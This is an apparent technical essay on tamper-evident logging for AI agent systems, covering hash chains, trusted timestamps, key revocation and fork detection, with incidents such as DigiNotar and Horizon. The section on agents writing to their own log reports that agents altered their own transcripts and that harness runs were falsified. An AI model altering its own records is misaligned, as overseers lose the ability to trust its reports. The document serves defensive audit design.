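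*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) builds the same two numbers into a safety system for agents that run for long periods. Its checkpoints authenticate the chain's latest fingerprint, the length of the log and some safety counters. A log shorter than the length recorded in a retained checkpoint fails the comparison. However, an administrator who can delete the latest checkpoints along with the latest entries can roll the log back to an earlier checkpoint.

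*Agent Flight Recorder* tested attacks at ten positions in its 10,000-event log, including the last two. A plain chain revealed a change to the second-to-last event, because the last event contained its fingerprint, but missed a change to the last event, which had no event after it. The system closed this gap by periodically sealing a batch of events in a Merkle tree, which committed to every event in the batch, including the last. A change to the newest event can still go undetected if it is made before the next seal.

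The more often the shop sends the numbers, the less the administrator can delete. At 1,000 attempts a day, spread evenly, an hourly copy leaves up to about 42 refunds exposed, while a copy every minute leaves fewer than one on average. Sending two numbers a minute takes almost no resources, so I see no argument for the hourly version.

The person who holds the numbers matters just as much. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source logging package for agents by Brian Kuan, and makes the point that a company that stores the count and the fingerprint itself proves integrity to itself and nothing to its customers. Kuan plans to earn money by storing them for other companies, so he benefits from this argument, but it is correct. (An outsider who signs the numbers after checking them against earlier ones is a witness.)

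### Moving the log out of reach

The two numbers can show that something is missing, but they can't restore it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. To recover what was deleted, the shop needs a copy stored where the administrator can't delete it.

The simplest arrangement is a separate cloud account that the accountant administers and to which the gateway can only add entries. Account recovery is usually the weak point. If password resets go to an email address that the shop's administrator manages, he can take over the account in a few minutes. The accountant should use her own address, and her firm should pay the bill, because providers close unpaid accounts.

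Write-once storage goes further, since it stops the accountant from altering the log too. Schneier and Kelsey give writable CDs and paper printouts as examples, and mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Cloud providers now offer write-once storage as a setting. In the governance mode of Amazon's version, Object Lock, staff with a special permission can still delete files early, but in compliance mode not even the account's owner can delete them before the retention period ends. Closing the account still removes the files, so write-once storage should also be in an account that the shop's administrator doesn't control.

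A customer's remark about her illness should not go into storage that nobody can erase, so her messages stay in their separate store. *aiAuthZ* instead encrypts each row's content separately and clears it when the retention period ends. It never deletes the row itself, and it records the clearing in the chain. The chain can still be verified because the row's fingerprint covers a hash of the content, not the encrypted content itself.

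A hardware recorder protects log entries locally. HardLog, for example, stores the log on a separate device attached to the computer, and the computer can add entries but can't make the device delete them. This suits machines with a poor network connection. It doesn't protect against someone who can physically tamper with the device, and entries that haven't yet reached the device are as exposed as in any other system.

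Database suppliers sell a related product for companies that want to keep their log in an ordinary database. Microsoft's SQL databases have ledger tables, which are meant to expose tampering even by the database's own administrators. The database hashes each transaction, links the hashes in a chain and produces a short digest of the whole. If the digest stays in the same database, an administrator can alter a record, recompute the hashes and replace the digest. The customer therefore has to store the digests elsewhere and regularly run the verification. A customer who does neither gets a slower table with no added protection against the administrator.

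| Arrangement | Who or what the shop still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Forward-secure keys | Whoever set up and holds the starting key |
| Separately administered account | The accountant and the cloud provider |
| Write-once storage | The provider, and whoever chose the retention period |
| Hardware recorder | The manufacturer, and anyone with physical access |
| Database ledger | Whoever holds the digests and checks them |
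| Two-person approval | At least one of the two people |

Every row also depends on the gateway, because an entry that was false on arrival stays false in all six.

### Separation of duties

Control AU-9 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. This leaves a large gap, because an administrator is by definition authorised. Optional additions to the control address this gap more directly. They include using write-once media, storing logs on a physically separate system, protecting them cryptographically, limiting the management of logging to a subset of the privileged users, and requiring two people to approve the deletion or movement of log data.

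A system can enforce the two-person rule with signatures. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, built such a system for when an agent has halted and a named person must decide whether it may resume. When the rule called for two signatures, the software rejected all 1,000 decisions with one real and one forged signature and all 1,000 signed twice by the same person.

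That test shows that the software counts keys correctly, but two keys belong to two people only if nobody can obtain both. In a small shop, the administrator who sets up the owner's laptop may well be able to copy the owner's key, and if he also manages the list of approved keys, he can add a key under an invented name. Fernandez rightly requires a signed decision for changes to that list. In the shop, the accountant would be one of the signatories and would approve changes to the log's settings, retention period and list of keys. The administrator would continue to run everything else.

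Requiring a second person should rarely delay urgent repairs, because only actions that remove or reduce records need one, and few of those are urgent. If a disk fills up at three in the morning, the administrator can add space alone, since that takes nothing away from the log. For the rare exception, the shop can use the same kind of emergency access described for the bank.

### DigiNotar's logs, 2011

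DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that issued the digital certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2011 an intruder broke in and issued false certificates. According to the 2012 final report by Fox-IT, the Dutch security firm that investigated, DigiNotar had divided its network into segments and kept the certificate servers in one that nobody could reach directly from the internet. The intruder got into that segment on 1 July through other compromised machines. He first tried to create false certificates on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July.

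The attacker had compromised all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers. DigiNotar generally kept the log files on those same servers, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* quotes Fox-IT's resulting conclusion that the logs could support inconclusive observations about unauthorised actions, but that a lack of suspicious entries could not show that no such actions had taken place.

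If a suspect could have edited a log, a suspicious entry is still some evidence of wrongdoing, because an intruder has little reason to invent evidence against himself, but the absence of such entries is almost no evidence that nothing happened. According to CIO, a trade magazine, the log deletions at DigiNotar prevented Fox-IT from determining which servers had issued the false certificates. On several servers, investigators found certificate serial numbers that did not match DigiNotar's official records, which suggested that the intruder had issued more certificates than previously thought.

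The design fault was that each server stored its own logs. If each server had sent its entries to a separately administered machine, the intruder could not have deleted those made before he took control of that server's logging. Records of the failed attempts on 2 July, eight days before the first success, might have survived. The separate machine would have needed its own administrators and passwords, because the intruder had already moved from one part of the network to another.

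### The Post Office's Horizon system, 2019

In the Horizon case, the people who could alter the accounts had authorised access to the system. Horizon is the British Post Office's accounting system, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied and supported. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, who run its local branches, over shortfalls that appeared in Horizon's figures. For years it denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

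In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found, in the High Court's Horizon Issues judgment, that Fujitsu's staff had been able to insert, edit and delete transaction data in branch accounts. The court also had to decide whether the system logged such actions. The records of privileged access were poor, and for years they showed that a support engineer had logged on and off but not what he had done in between.

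Neither a subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall nor the Post Office could use such a log to show whether an engineer had caused the loss. Barrett and colleagues' warning about open-ended sessions applies here too, with much higher stakes, because courts convicted people based on Horizon's figures.

To fix this, each privileged change should create a separate log entry with the engineer's name, the reason, and the values before and after. A different team should keep those entries, and the person whose account has changed should receive a copy. In the refund shop, the customer would get an automatic email whenever somebody corrects a refund by hand, and so would have a partial record that no administrator could alter or delete.

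### Agents that can write to their own log

An agent isn't usually called an administrator, but it may have the same powers over its log. Pirch and colleagues examined four agent systems, including the popular OpenClaw, and found that all four enforce file access at the same privilege level at which they process incoming text. If such a system keeps its run record as an ordinary file, the record's protection from the agent is only as strong as the software that processes strangers' messages. Agents have already altered their own records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), outside researchers found small alterations by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face intrusion.

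Fernandez tested whether a keyed hash chain would reveal alterations to an agent system's log. The log contained the signed human decisions about halted agents, and each test used a log of ten entries. The test program altered the log in five ways, 100 times each:

- it changed a field in a middle entry;
- it deleted the middle entry;
- it swapped the first two entries;
- it replaced a tag with random characters;
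- it forged the first entry's tag and copied the forged value into the second entry, so that the two appeared to match.

The verifier detected all 500 alterations, but the attacker never had the key. Fernandez says this when explaining that the last and most sophisticated method fails because an attacker can't compute a valid tag without the key. So the result covers an outsider who can write to the file, or an agent that can edit it but can't read the key. An administrator who runs the logging program has the key, and could alter an entry and recompute the tags from that entry to the end of the log.

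The attacks also did not include truncation, the removal of entries from the end of the log. Deleting an entry breaks the chain only if a later entry remains, although Fernandez writes that any deletion breaks it. If the test had removed the last entry instead of the middle one, the remaining nine would have verified, unless the verifier knew from another source that there should be ten.

The 500 trials also provide little more evidence than five would. A keyed chain either detects a given kind of alteration or it doesn't, so repeating the same alteration 100 times mainly confirms that the program has no intermittent bugs. One test in which the attacker had the key and another in which the end of the chain was cut off would have been more informative than the 495 repetitions.

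An administrator who has the chain's key still can't rewrite a decision that the owner signed, because he lacks the owner's private key. But he can delete the whole decision and rebuild the chain without it.

Having a separate process write the log protects against an agent or its harness better than any of these measures. Zhao reports that in the 28 runs that Dai and colleagues falsified, a log kept outside the harness revealed every omission and invention that the hash chain had missed. For the refund agent, the process that runs the model should have no permission to write to the stored log and no access to the log's keys or settings. The gateway writes the entries under a different account, and a copy goes to the accountant's storage before the bank pays the refund.

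## Timestamps and revoked signing keys

The accountant's copy shows her roughly when each entry arrived. Anyone who doesn't have her copy, or doesn't trust her, depends on the time inside the entry, which comes from the gateway's own clock. On Wednesday, the administrator can set that clock back to Monday and run the gateway to get entries dated Monday. He can also make the program write any date he likes. If the gateway signs its entries, the signature covers the false date too.

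A hash chain fixes the order of the entries but not their times. A reader will notice dates that are out of order, but an administrator who rebuilds the chain can rewrite them to be in order, so someone outside the organization has to supply the time.

### How a trusted timestamp works

A trusted timestamp is a signed statement by an outside party that a given fingerprint existed at a given time. The usual protocol is RFC 3161, an internet standard by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The outside party is called a timestamping authority. Suppose the gateway wants a timestamp for the toy log of three refunds, whose latest fingerprint is 766:

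1. The gateway sends the authority the fingerprint 766, the name of the hash function and a nonce, which is a large random number that it uses only once.
2. The authority checks that it accepts this hash function and that the fingerprint has the right length. It never receives the entries, so it learns nothing about the customers.
3. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, and signs everything with a key that it uses only for timestamps. The signed result is called a token.
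4. The gateway checks the signature and confirms that the token contains its own fingerprint and nonce. An old reply that somebody recorded and sent again would have the wrong nonce. The gateway also checks that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate, the signed document that links the authority's name to its public key.
5. A year later, the accountant recomputes the chain from the stored entries, gets 766 and compares it with the token. If the two match and the authority's signature is valid, all three refunds existed in exactly this form at the time in the token.

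A token may also state how accurate its time is. Suppose one token has the time 10:00:00 and another 10:00:01.5, each accurate to within one second. The 1.5-second difference is smaller than the combined margin of two seconds, so nobody can tell which came first. An authority can promise that its own tokens are always in order, but that promise doesn't cover another authority's tokens.

The authority does not check whether an entry is true before stamping it, and its token does not name the requester. An administrator can therefore keep two versions of the log, one with €900 and one with €90, get both stamped and later present whichever one suits him. The standard also allows an organisation to run its own authority for internal use, but in the shop the administrator would then control that authority's clock too.

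Newer log formats can use the same tokens. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* (Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, 2026) standardised a way to carry them in COSE. SCITT, the framework on which Kamimura based his refusal log, uses COSE as its signature format.

### Linked timestamps

An authority might agree, for a fee, to backdate a token to last Monday for the shop, and that token would look just like a correctly dated one. Ten years before RFC 3161, *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed a service that can't easily backdate tokens, because it links each timestamp to its neighbours.

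Suppose the service receives request 501 from a law firm, 502 from a shop and 503 from a laboratory. The shop's timestamp contains its number, the time, the shop's identity and the shop's fingerprint. It also contains the law firm's time, identity and fingerprint, and a hash of the linking data in the law firm's timestamp. When the laboratory's request arrives, the service tells the shop who sent it. Anyone who doubts the shop's timestamp can then ask the laboratory for timestamp 503 and check that it contains the shop's fingerprint. Anyone still in doubt can continue to 504 and 505, or go back to 501.

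On Wednesday, the service can no longer insert a timestamp dated Monday for the shop, because the laboratory already has the timestamp that followed, which doesn't contain the new fingerprint. The service also can't issue a timestamp dated next Friday, because that timestamp would have to include the requests that will arrive just before it.

Haber and Stornetta note that someone could still cheat in one way, by preparing a chain of false timestamps long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. The scheme also fails if the other clients lose their timestamps. In a second version, each timestamp therefore includes data from several earlier requests, so any one of several later clients can confirm it. Surety, a company they helped found, later made a false chain much harder to pass off by printing a fingerprint every week in *The New York Times*, which thousands of libraries kept.

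Haber and Stornetta's other proposal needs no central service. The document's fingerprint selects *k* clients as if at random, and each of them must sign the time. A cheat has to keep altering the document until the fingerprint selects only his accomplices. If a share *ε* of clients would help him, he needs about (1/*ε*)ᵏ attempts. With 10% dishonest clients and 10 signatures, that is ten billion attempts, which a fast computer can make within minutes. With 25 signatures it is 10²⁵, which is out of his reach. They argue that the method works even if 90% of clients are corruptible. The arithmetic supports this, but for the same protection the shop would then have to collect about 550 signatures, which is a lot for a €90 refund.

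### Proving that an entry was not made earlier

A timestamp from 11:00 proves only that an entry existed by then. The gateway may have written it at 10:59 or a month earlier. Haber and Stornetta point out that no timestamping method can rule out an earlier date if time may pass between creating a document and stamping it.

To rule out preparation in advance, the entry has to contain something that nobody could have known earlier. Kidnappers photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper for this reason. For a log, the value must also be too long to guess. If the gateway included the numbers of a lottery that draws 6 balls from 49, an administrator could prepare an entry for each of the 13,983,816 possible results before the draw and keep the one that matched. This is infeasible with a random 256-bit value. NIST runs a public beacon that publishes a new 512-bit random value every minute.

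The gateway may not even need a beacon, because the shop can't predict the authority's signature on the previous token:

1. At 10:00 the gateway receives a token and copies it into the next log entry.
2. Every later entry depends on that token through the hash chain.
3. At 11:00 the gateway gets a token for the latest fingerprint.

If the authority is honest, all the entries between the two tokens were made between 10:00 and 11:00. With a token every minute, the gateway can date each entry to within about a minute.

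These limits apply to the entry, not the payment. The gateway could pay €900 at 09:10 and write the entry at 10:30, and both tokens would still be correct. Haber and Stornetta suggest making the timestamp part of the event itself. In one of their examples, a telephone exchange can't process a call without the linking data from the previous call. The shop comes close to this if the gateway gets a token for each intent entry before it contacts the bank, but the authority then becomes another service whose failure can stop refunds.

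### Keeping the clocks right

Most wrong timestamps in a log are accidental. Computer clocks drift. If the harness's clock is 40 seconds behind the gateway's, its record of a refund may seem to show that the agent received the bank's answer before the gateway sent the request.

Most computers correct their clocks over the internet with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). According to *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), NTP lacks essential security features. Its newer companion, Network Time Security (NTS), lets a computer check that a reply came from the chosen server, but not whether that server's time is correct.

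The Roughtime protocol can produce evidence against a time server. The client sends a nonce, and the server returns a signed reply that depends on the nonce and contains the time and a margin of error. The server can't have prepared this reply before it received the nonce. The client then hashes the whole reply together with a new random number and uses the result as the nonce for the next server, which proves the order of the replies.

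Suppose server A replies that the time is 10:05:00, and server B later replies that it is 10:00:01, each with a margin of 3 seconds. A's reply puts the time at 10:04:57 or later, but B's puts it at 10:00:04 or earlier, even though B answered after A. At least one server must be wrong, and the client can show anyone the signed replies as proof.

The client queries at least three servers twice in the same order. If server A's clock is five minutes slow and A answers first, its 09:55 followed by server B's 10:00 looks normal. In the second round, A's 09:55 comes after B's 10:00, so the two times contradict each other.

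The replies prove that at least one server was wrong but not which one. Ladd and Dansarie leave that decision to a process that somebody still has to design, and suggest an online forum of human observers as a simple option. The protocol is also still provisional. Ira (2026), in *Document Action*, forwarded the 17 March 2026 announcement that the IETF's steering group had approved Roughtime as an experimental standard, and added that cloud and content delivery networks already use it widely. Minutes of a 21 July meeting (IETF, 2026) list the text as still with the editor who prepares standards for publication, and record that few programs supported one of the protocol's two transport methods and that mismatched draft versions remained an obstacle. The shop can use NTS for its clocks now and add Roughtime as an extra check once the software is stable.

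Financial markets need far more accurate clocks, because the order of two trades may depend on a fraction of a millisecond. A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* lists Regulation (EU) 2025/1155, which replaced the EU's earlier clock rules from 2 March 2026. According to the recitals on Europalov, a website that tracks EU law, the required accuracy depends on the kind of business and the speed of a firm's systems. The repealed rules allowed clocks to differ from standard time by at most one millisecond or 100 microseconds, according to *Time-stamping and business clocks synchronisation under MiFID II*. Firms should take their limit from the new regulation, since many guides still give the old figures.

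Synchronised clocks make timestamps reliable only if the administrators who run them are honest, because an administrator can switch off synchronisation and then backdate an entry.

### WoSign's backdated certificates

WoSign, a Chinese company, was a certificate authority like DigiNotar. From 1 January 2016, industry rules prohibited new certificates based on SHA-1, an increasingly insecure hash function. Browser makers planned to enforce this by checking each certificate's issue date, which the certificate authority itself writes.

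By July 2016, it was known that a small change to a request on StartEncrypt, the automated service of WoSign's sister company StartCom, produced a SHA-1 certificate with a start date of 20 December 2015, months before the request was made. WoSign explained that it had stopped using the relevant code on 20 December. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, investigated further and concluded that WoSign had backdated certificates to get around the SHA-1 deadline.

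Certificates can also contain proof of backdating. Many include a signed timestamp from a public certificate log, which the authority has to obtain before it signs the final certificate. If that timestamp is from January, the authority can't have signed the certificate in December, even if its issue date is in December.

In October 2016 Mozilla announced that Firefox would reject WoSign and StartCom certificates dated after 21 October. This rule again relied on dates written by WoSign, so Mozilla added that it would immediately and permanently remove all trust if it discovered more backdating. That was a sensible compromise, because rejecting every certificate at once would have cut off many websites whose owners had done nothing wrong. But Mozilla had only that threat to protect the cut-off date, and an outside timestamp on every certificate would have protected it better.

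### Retired keys and stolen keys

Revocation is the published withdrawal of trust in a signing key or its certificate. An organisation may revoke a key because it has a newer one, or because someone has stolen the old one. If the organisation is only replacing the key, nobody else has ever had it, so the old signatures are still good. A thief, however, can sign new entries and backdate them, which casts doubt on the old signatures too.

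Adams and colleagues set rules for what happens to existing tokens when a timestamping authority's own certificate is revoked:

| Reason in the revocation notice | Tokens from before the revocation | Tokens from after it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a newer key, end of operation, change of affiliation, or "unspecified" | Remain valid | Invalid |
| Key compromise | No longer trustworthy | No longer trustworthy |
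| No reason given | Invalid | Invalid |

An authority's old tokens stay valid if it writes "unspecified" in the reason field, but they all become invalid if it leaves the field empty. This is easy to get wrong because RFC 5280, the general internet standard for certificates, recommends leaving the field empty instead of writing "unspecified". An authority that retires a key should therefore state a specific reason, such as "superseded".

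The compromise rule is so strict because the authority's signature is the only evidence for the time in a token, so a thief with the authority's key can make a token for any date. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority's own record of its tokens may help separate genuine ones from forgeries. As an alternative, they suggest getting tokens from two authorities, which the shop should do for its daily checkpoints because a thief would then need both keys.

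A stolen gateway key does less damage if an outside authority has timestamped the gateway's signatures. Adams and colleagues have the verifier check that the timestamp token dates from within the validity period of the signer's certificate and, if the certificate was revoked, from before the revocation. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, 2003) gives the same conditions and concludes that a token meeting them proves that the signer made the signature while the certificate was valid.

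### A stolen gateway key, hour by hour

Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund attempts a day, spread evenly. The gateway signs every entry and, every hour, gets a token for its latest fingerprint. On Tuesday the program that requests the tokens crashes just after the 08:00 token, and nobody notices. At 09:00 an intruder copies the gateway's signing key. An engineer discovers the theft on Thursday at 14:00, and the shop publishes the revocation at 15:00. We leave out the accountant's copies and the bank's statement to isolate what the tokens prove.

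| Date in the entry | Attempts | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to Tuesday 08:00 | All earlier ones | Provable | The token fixed the entries an hour before the theft |
| Tuesday 08:00 to 09:00 | About 42 | Genuine but unprovable | The thief can forge entries with the same dates and valid signatures |
| Tuesday 09:00 to Thursday 15:00 | 2,250 | Suspect | The gateway and the thief could both sign |
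| After Thursday 15:00 | None that count | Rejected | Anyone who has the revocation notice refuses the key |

The 42 entries in the second row are genuine records from the gateway. But on Wednesday the thief can write another entry, date it Tuesday 08:30 and sign it with the same key, and an outsider can't tell it from the real ones. A timestamp token issued at 09:00 would have proved that all 42 already existed, so outsiders could still trust them. If the accountant received her copies before 09:00, they prove the same about those entries to anyone who trusts her.

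Hourly tokens issued on Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday would have helped less, because a token shows when an entry existed but not who signed it. They would still have stopped the thief from inserting an entry on Thursday into Tuesday's part of the chain.

The hour between discovery and revocation needlessly adds another 42 suspect attempts. The shop should stop the gateway at 14:00 and hold new refunds until it has a new key.

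The thief's options also depend on what else he controls. If he has only the key, he can't add entries to the log store, but he can show a customer or a court a forged log entry with a valid signature. The shop can answer that the entry isn't in its log, but this is convincing only if an outsider has a copy of the log's checkpoints.

### The effective time of a revocation

A revocation notice needs to state both when the owner revoked the key and the time from which nobody should trust it. Suppose a shop revokes a stolen signing key on Thursday at 15:00, but nobody should trust the key from Tuesday at 09:00 onward. If the notice gives only the Thursday time, a verifier will accept a forgery that the thief had timestamped on Wednesday, because its timestamp token is genuine and predates the revocation. RFC 5280 has an optional field for the earlier time, called the invalidity date, and the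 verifier has to use it.

The shop can benefit from giving a false effective time for the revocation. If it regrets an entry that it signed on Monday, it can claim that someone stole the key on Sunday. An administrator who forged an entry on Tuesday morning might date the theft to Tuesday afternoon so that the forgery counts as genuine. The shop should therefore send the revocation notice to the accountant and get an outside timestamp for it. If investigators later find a more accurate date, the shop should add a second notice that explains the change and leave the first in place.

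This stops the shop from quietly changing the stated time once a customer has sued, but it doesn't guarantee that the time was correct in the first place. Adams and colleagues also allow the parties to agree on how long a signer has to report a stolen key. No signature is final until that period ends. With a limit of seven days, the shop can't disown Monday's entries after the following Monday. The limit protects the customers, but if the shop takes a month to discover a theft, it has to answer for whatever the thief signed.

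Investigators often can't date a theft to the hour. If they know only that the intruder copied the key between Monday 20:00 and Tuesday 09:00, the effective time has to be Monday 20:00, the earliest possible moment. The token from Tuesday 08:00 then no longer proves who wrote the entries since Monday evening, because the intruder may already have had the key and had forged entries stamped. The last useful token is the one from Monday 20:00. About 500 attempts that used to be provable are now suspect, along with the 42 that were genuine but unprovable, so the number of suspect attempts rises from 2,250 to about 2,790. If the range had started on Tuesday at 08:15 instead, every entry up to the 08:00 token would still be provable.

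The number of suspect entries therefore depends on how well the shop can date the break-in. The evidence for that date is in other logs, such as the key store's record of who used the key, so those logs should go to outside storage too. Forward-secure keys would also limit the damage, because a thief who arrived at 09:00 would not find the key from 08:30.

### The stolen key of DigiCert's CT2 log

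DigiCert, a large certificate authority, dealt with such a theft in May 2020. It ran several public logs for Certificate Transparency, a system in which certificate authorities register the certificates they issue. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed, timestamped receipt, and Chrome requires these receipts before it trusts a website's certificate.

DigiCert announced on 3 May that an intruder had gained access to the signing key of its log CT2 the previous evening, through a flaw in Salt, a server management tool. The company thought the intruder had not noticed the key and had used the machines for other purposes. It still advised everyone to distrust receipts issued after the break-in and asked for the log to be removed from the list of trusted logs.

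Chrome retired the CT2 log, but a receipt from a retired log can still count if it is dated before the cut-off. Websites with older certificates therefore continued to work, while a certificate with a later CT2 receipt needed receipts from other logs.

This treatment has a weakness because only the key that the intruder could have copied protects the date in a receipt. He could have signed a receipt in June and dated it April. Two other protections made such a forgery less useful. Chrome already required receipts from more than one log, so the intruder would have needed a second key. Outsiders also had copies of CT2's checkpoints from before the break-in, so anyone who looked for the certificate behind a false April receipt would not have found it in the April log, although a browser that checks only the date would not detect this.

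DigiCert found the break-in within about a day and could date it to a particular evening. The refund shop took 53 hours to discover that its key had been stolen, and it had no token for the hour before the theft.

### Sigstore's ten-minute certificates

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids most revocations by using certificates that expire after ten minutes. A developer or program proves its identity through an existing login, and Sigstore issues a certificate for a new key. The signer then signs the file and discards the key.

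Anyone who checks the signature later will see an expired certificate, so they need proof that the signer used the key within those ten minutes. Without that proof, the short lifetime gives no protection, because a thief who steals a key at 09:00 could use it a year later and claim to have signed at 09:05. Ladd and Dansarie warn of the same problem in Roughtime, where a thief can use a server's temporary key after it expires to sign times within its old validity period.

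In the first version of Rekor, Sigstore's public log, the proof came from the log itself, which signed a receipt stating when it had added the entry. That time came from the log's internal clock and was not part of the data that its Merkle tree protected. Anyone who controlled the log's signing key could therefore have issued a receipt with a false time without changing the tree.

Rekor v2, which Sigstore released for general use in October 2025, no longer supplies a time. The signer gets an RFC 3161 token from a timestamping authority, and the verifier checks that the token's time is within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The log now proves only that it contains the entry. This is better because someone who controls only the log can no longer falsify the time. A thief who has an expired key and controls the authority can still backdate a signature, but he has to enter it in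 the public log, where the key's owner may notice it. Sigstore runs a timestamping authority as well as the log, however, so a user who worries about Sigstore itself should add a token from an authority run by someone else. Debian's source archive includes a policy for the authority's software, which covers how such authorities should synchronise their clocks and refers users to each authority's practice statement for details.

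Short-lived certificates would reduce the shop's losses considerably. If the gateway used a new key every ten minutes and got a token for each, a thief who copied one key would put about seven attempts in doubt instead of 2,250. But this assumes that he steals a key and leaves. If he controls the gateway, he can request a new certificate every ten minutes.

### Changing keys for agents

Agents make key management harder because a company may start hundreds of them in a day and stop each after a few minutes. If they all sign with one key, theft of that key casts doubt on every entry, and nobody can tell which agent signed what. A separate short-lived key for each run solves both problems. A component outside the agent should hold the key, because an agent that can read its own key can be manipulated into revealing it.

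Keys that last longer, such as the gateway's, need a regular replacement, known as rotation. In the shop it could work like this:

1. The gateway creates the new key pair and writes the new public key to the log, in an entry signed with the old key.
2. The accountant confirms the change and signs it too. Without her signature, someone who had stolen the old key could name his own key as the successor.
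3. The gateway gets an outside timestamp for this entry, then signs the next entry with the new key.
4. The shop destroys the old private key and revokes its certificate as "superseded".
5. The accountant keeps the old public key, the certificate and the dates between which it was in use.

Teams often forget to keep old public keys, and without them they can't verify the entries signed with the matching private keys. They should destroy only the old private keys, so that no one can steal them later.

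If the shop rotates its key every month, a theft of the current key affects at most a month of entries, even if the shop can't tell when the theft happened. Without rotation, it would affect every entry since the gateway's first day. Rotating more often reduces the number of affected entries further, but each change is another chance for a mistake, so the shop should automate everything except the accountant's approval.

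### Renewing old timestamps

If the shop keeps refund records for ten years, someone may break the cryptography behind their timestamps in that time. RFC 3161 gives the fingerprint lengths of two hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, as examples, and researchers have since found ways to make two different files with the same fingerprint under either function. Haber and Stornetta saw the problem in 1991. Breaking a hash function calls into question every timestamp based on it, whereas bank transfers already made remain valid even if someone later breaks the method that protected them.

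Their solution is to renew the timestamp with a newer method before anyone breaks the old one. Suppose the shop has a token from 2026 and experts begin to doubt its hash function in 2031. The shop then gets a new token that covers both the log and the old token. If the old function is broken in 2034, the 2031 token still shows that the log and its 2026 token existed before anyone could forge them, so the 2026 date still holds.

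The new fingerprint has to cover the log entries themselves, so the shop has to keep the original entries in a readable form. If the shop stamps only the old token, the new timestamp protects a fingerprint made with the old function, and after 2034 someone may be able to produce different entries that match it. Renewing in 2035 would be too late, because a forger could have made a false 2026 token in 2034.

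Signatures can also become unreliable over time, since a sufficiently large quantum computer could break most of the methods in use today. Ladd and Dansarie write that the current version of Roughtime would not be secure against one. Replacements are becoming available. Potaroo's *Internet Documents* lists a May 2026 standard for using ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, in the JOSE and COSE formats. Linked timestamps are less exposed because their order depends on hashes. Haber and Stornetta note that the limits on time in their linking scheme don't depend on signatures, so a fingerprint printed in a 2026 newspaper would still be good evidence if every signature from that year became worthless.

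A token can also become hard to verify even when nothing has been broken. The verifier needs to know whether the authority's certificate was valid when the token was issued, but the authority may have closed and its revocation lists may no longer be online. Adams and colleagues recommend stamping the token again if authentic copies of the old revocation lists are available, and having it notarised if they aren't. The shop should save the authority's certificate and the current revocation list with each token, and renew all of it a year or so before the certificate expires.

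## Detecting a log that shows different histories to different readers

Timestamps don't stop the shop from keeping two versions of its log, and it may have a reason to. To recover €810 from the customer who returned the headphones, the shop needs a log that shows a refund of €900. But a regulator has asked how often the agent makes mistakes, and a log that shows €90 would give him no reason to complain.

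The log is a Merkle tree of four refunds. In this toy version, an entry's fingerprint is its amount in euros. To combine two fingerprints, the shop multiplies the left one by 31, adds the right one and takes the remainder after dividing by 997.

| | Log shown to the customer | Log shown to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | €40 and €900, combined 146 | €40 and €90, combined 333 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | €25 and €55, combined 830 | €25 and €55, combined 830 |
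| Top value | 371 | 186 |
| Shop's signature on the checkpoint | Valid | Valid |

The customer receives the checkpoint "4 entries, 371" and an inclusion proof, which shows that her refund is in the tree. The proof consists of her own entry and the numbers 40 and 830. She computes 31 × 40 + 900, which leaves 146, and then 31 × 146 + 830, which leaves 371. The regulator receives all four entries, rebuilds the tree and gets 186, which matches his own checkpoint, so neither he nor the customer has any reason for suspicion.

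### Why one reader can't find the fork

If the shop had been honest and really refunded €90, the regulator would have received exactly the same entries, top value and signature. Any test he runs on them would give the same result in both cases, so a better hash function or a stronger signature wouldn't help him. He needs information from somebody who may have seen the other version.

*Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) considers this problem for people who share files on a server they don't trust. The paper describes immediate detection of any misbehaviour by the server as unachievable, and offers a weaker guarantee called fork consistency. If the server hides even one of a user's changes from another user, the two will never see each other's changes again, and they can easily detect this once they communicate.

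The file system SUNDR puts this into practice. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) explains the idea with a simplified version in which the server keeps a list of every operation. Before each operation, a user checks that her previous one is still in the list, then signs the new operation together with the whole history before it. Suppose Alice changes a file and the server hides the change from Bob, who then signs a history without it. The server can't show Bob any of Alice's later work, because her signature on that work also covers the change he never saw.

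After a single lie, the server must therefore keep each of the two users from ever seeing the other's history. Likewise, once the shop has given the regulator 186, every later checkpoint it shows him must extend that version, and one checkpoint from the customer would expose the fork.

Li and colleagues also suggest a way to limit how long users can be shown different histories without knowing it. A trusted machine, which they call a "time stamp box", updates a single file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that they all shared one history until at most five seconds ago. In the shop, the accountant's computer could do the same by adding a signed entry every minute.

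SUNDR has an advantage over the refund log because its users sign their own changes, while the shop alone writes and signs the refund log. Crosby and Wallach (2009) point out this difference in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* and design for an operator that nobody trusts. The operator must repeatedly prove that each new checkpoint extends the earlier ones.

### Growing from four entries to seven

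Three more refunds arrive, of €80, €15 and €30. The first two combine to 501, and combining that result with the third gives 606. The new top value is the remainder when 31 × 371 + 606 = 12,107 is divided by 997, which is 143.

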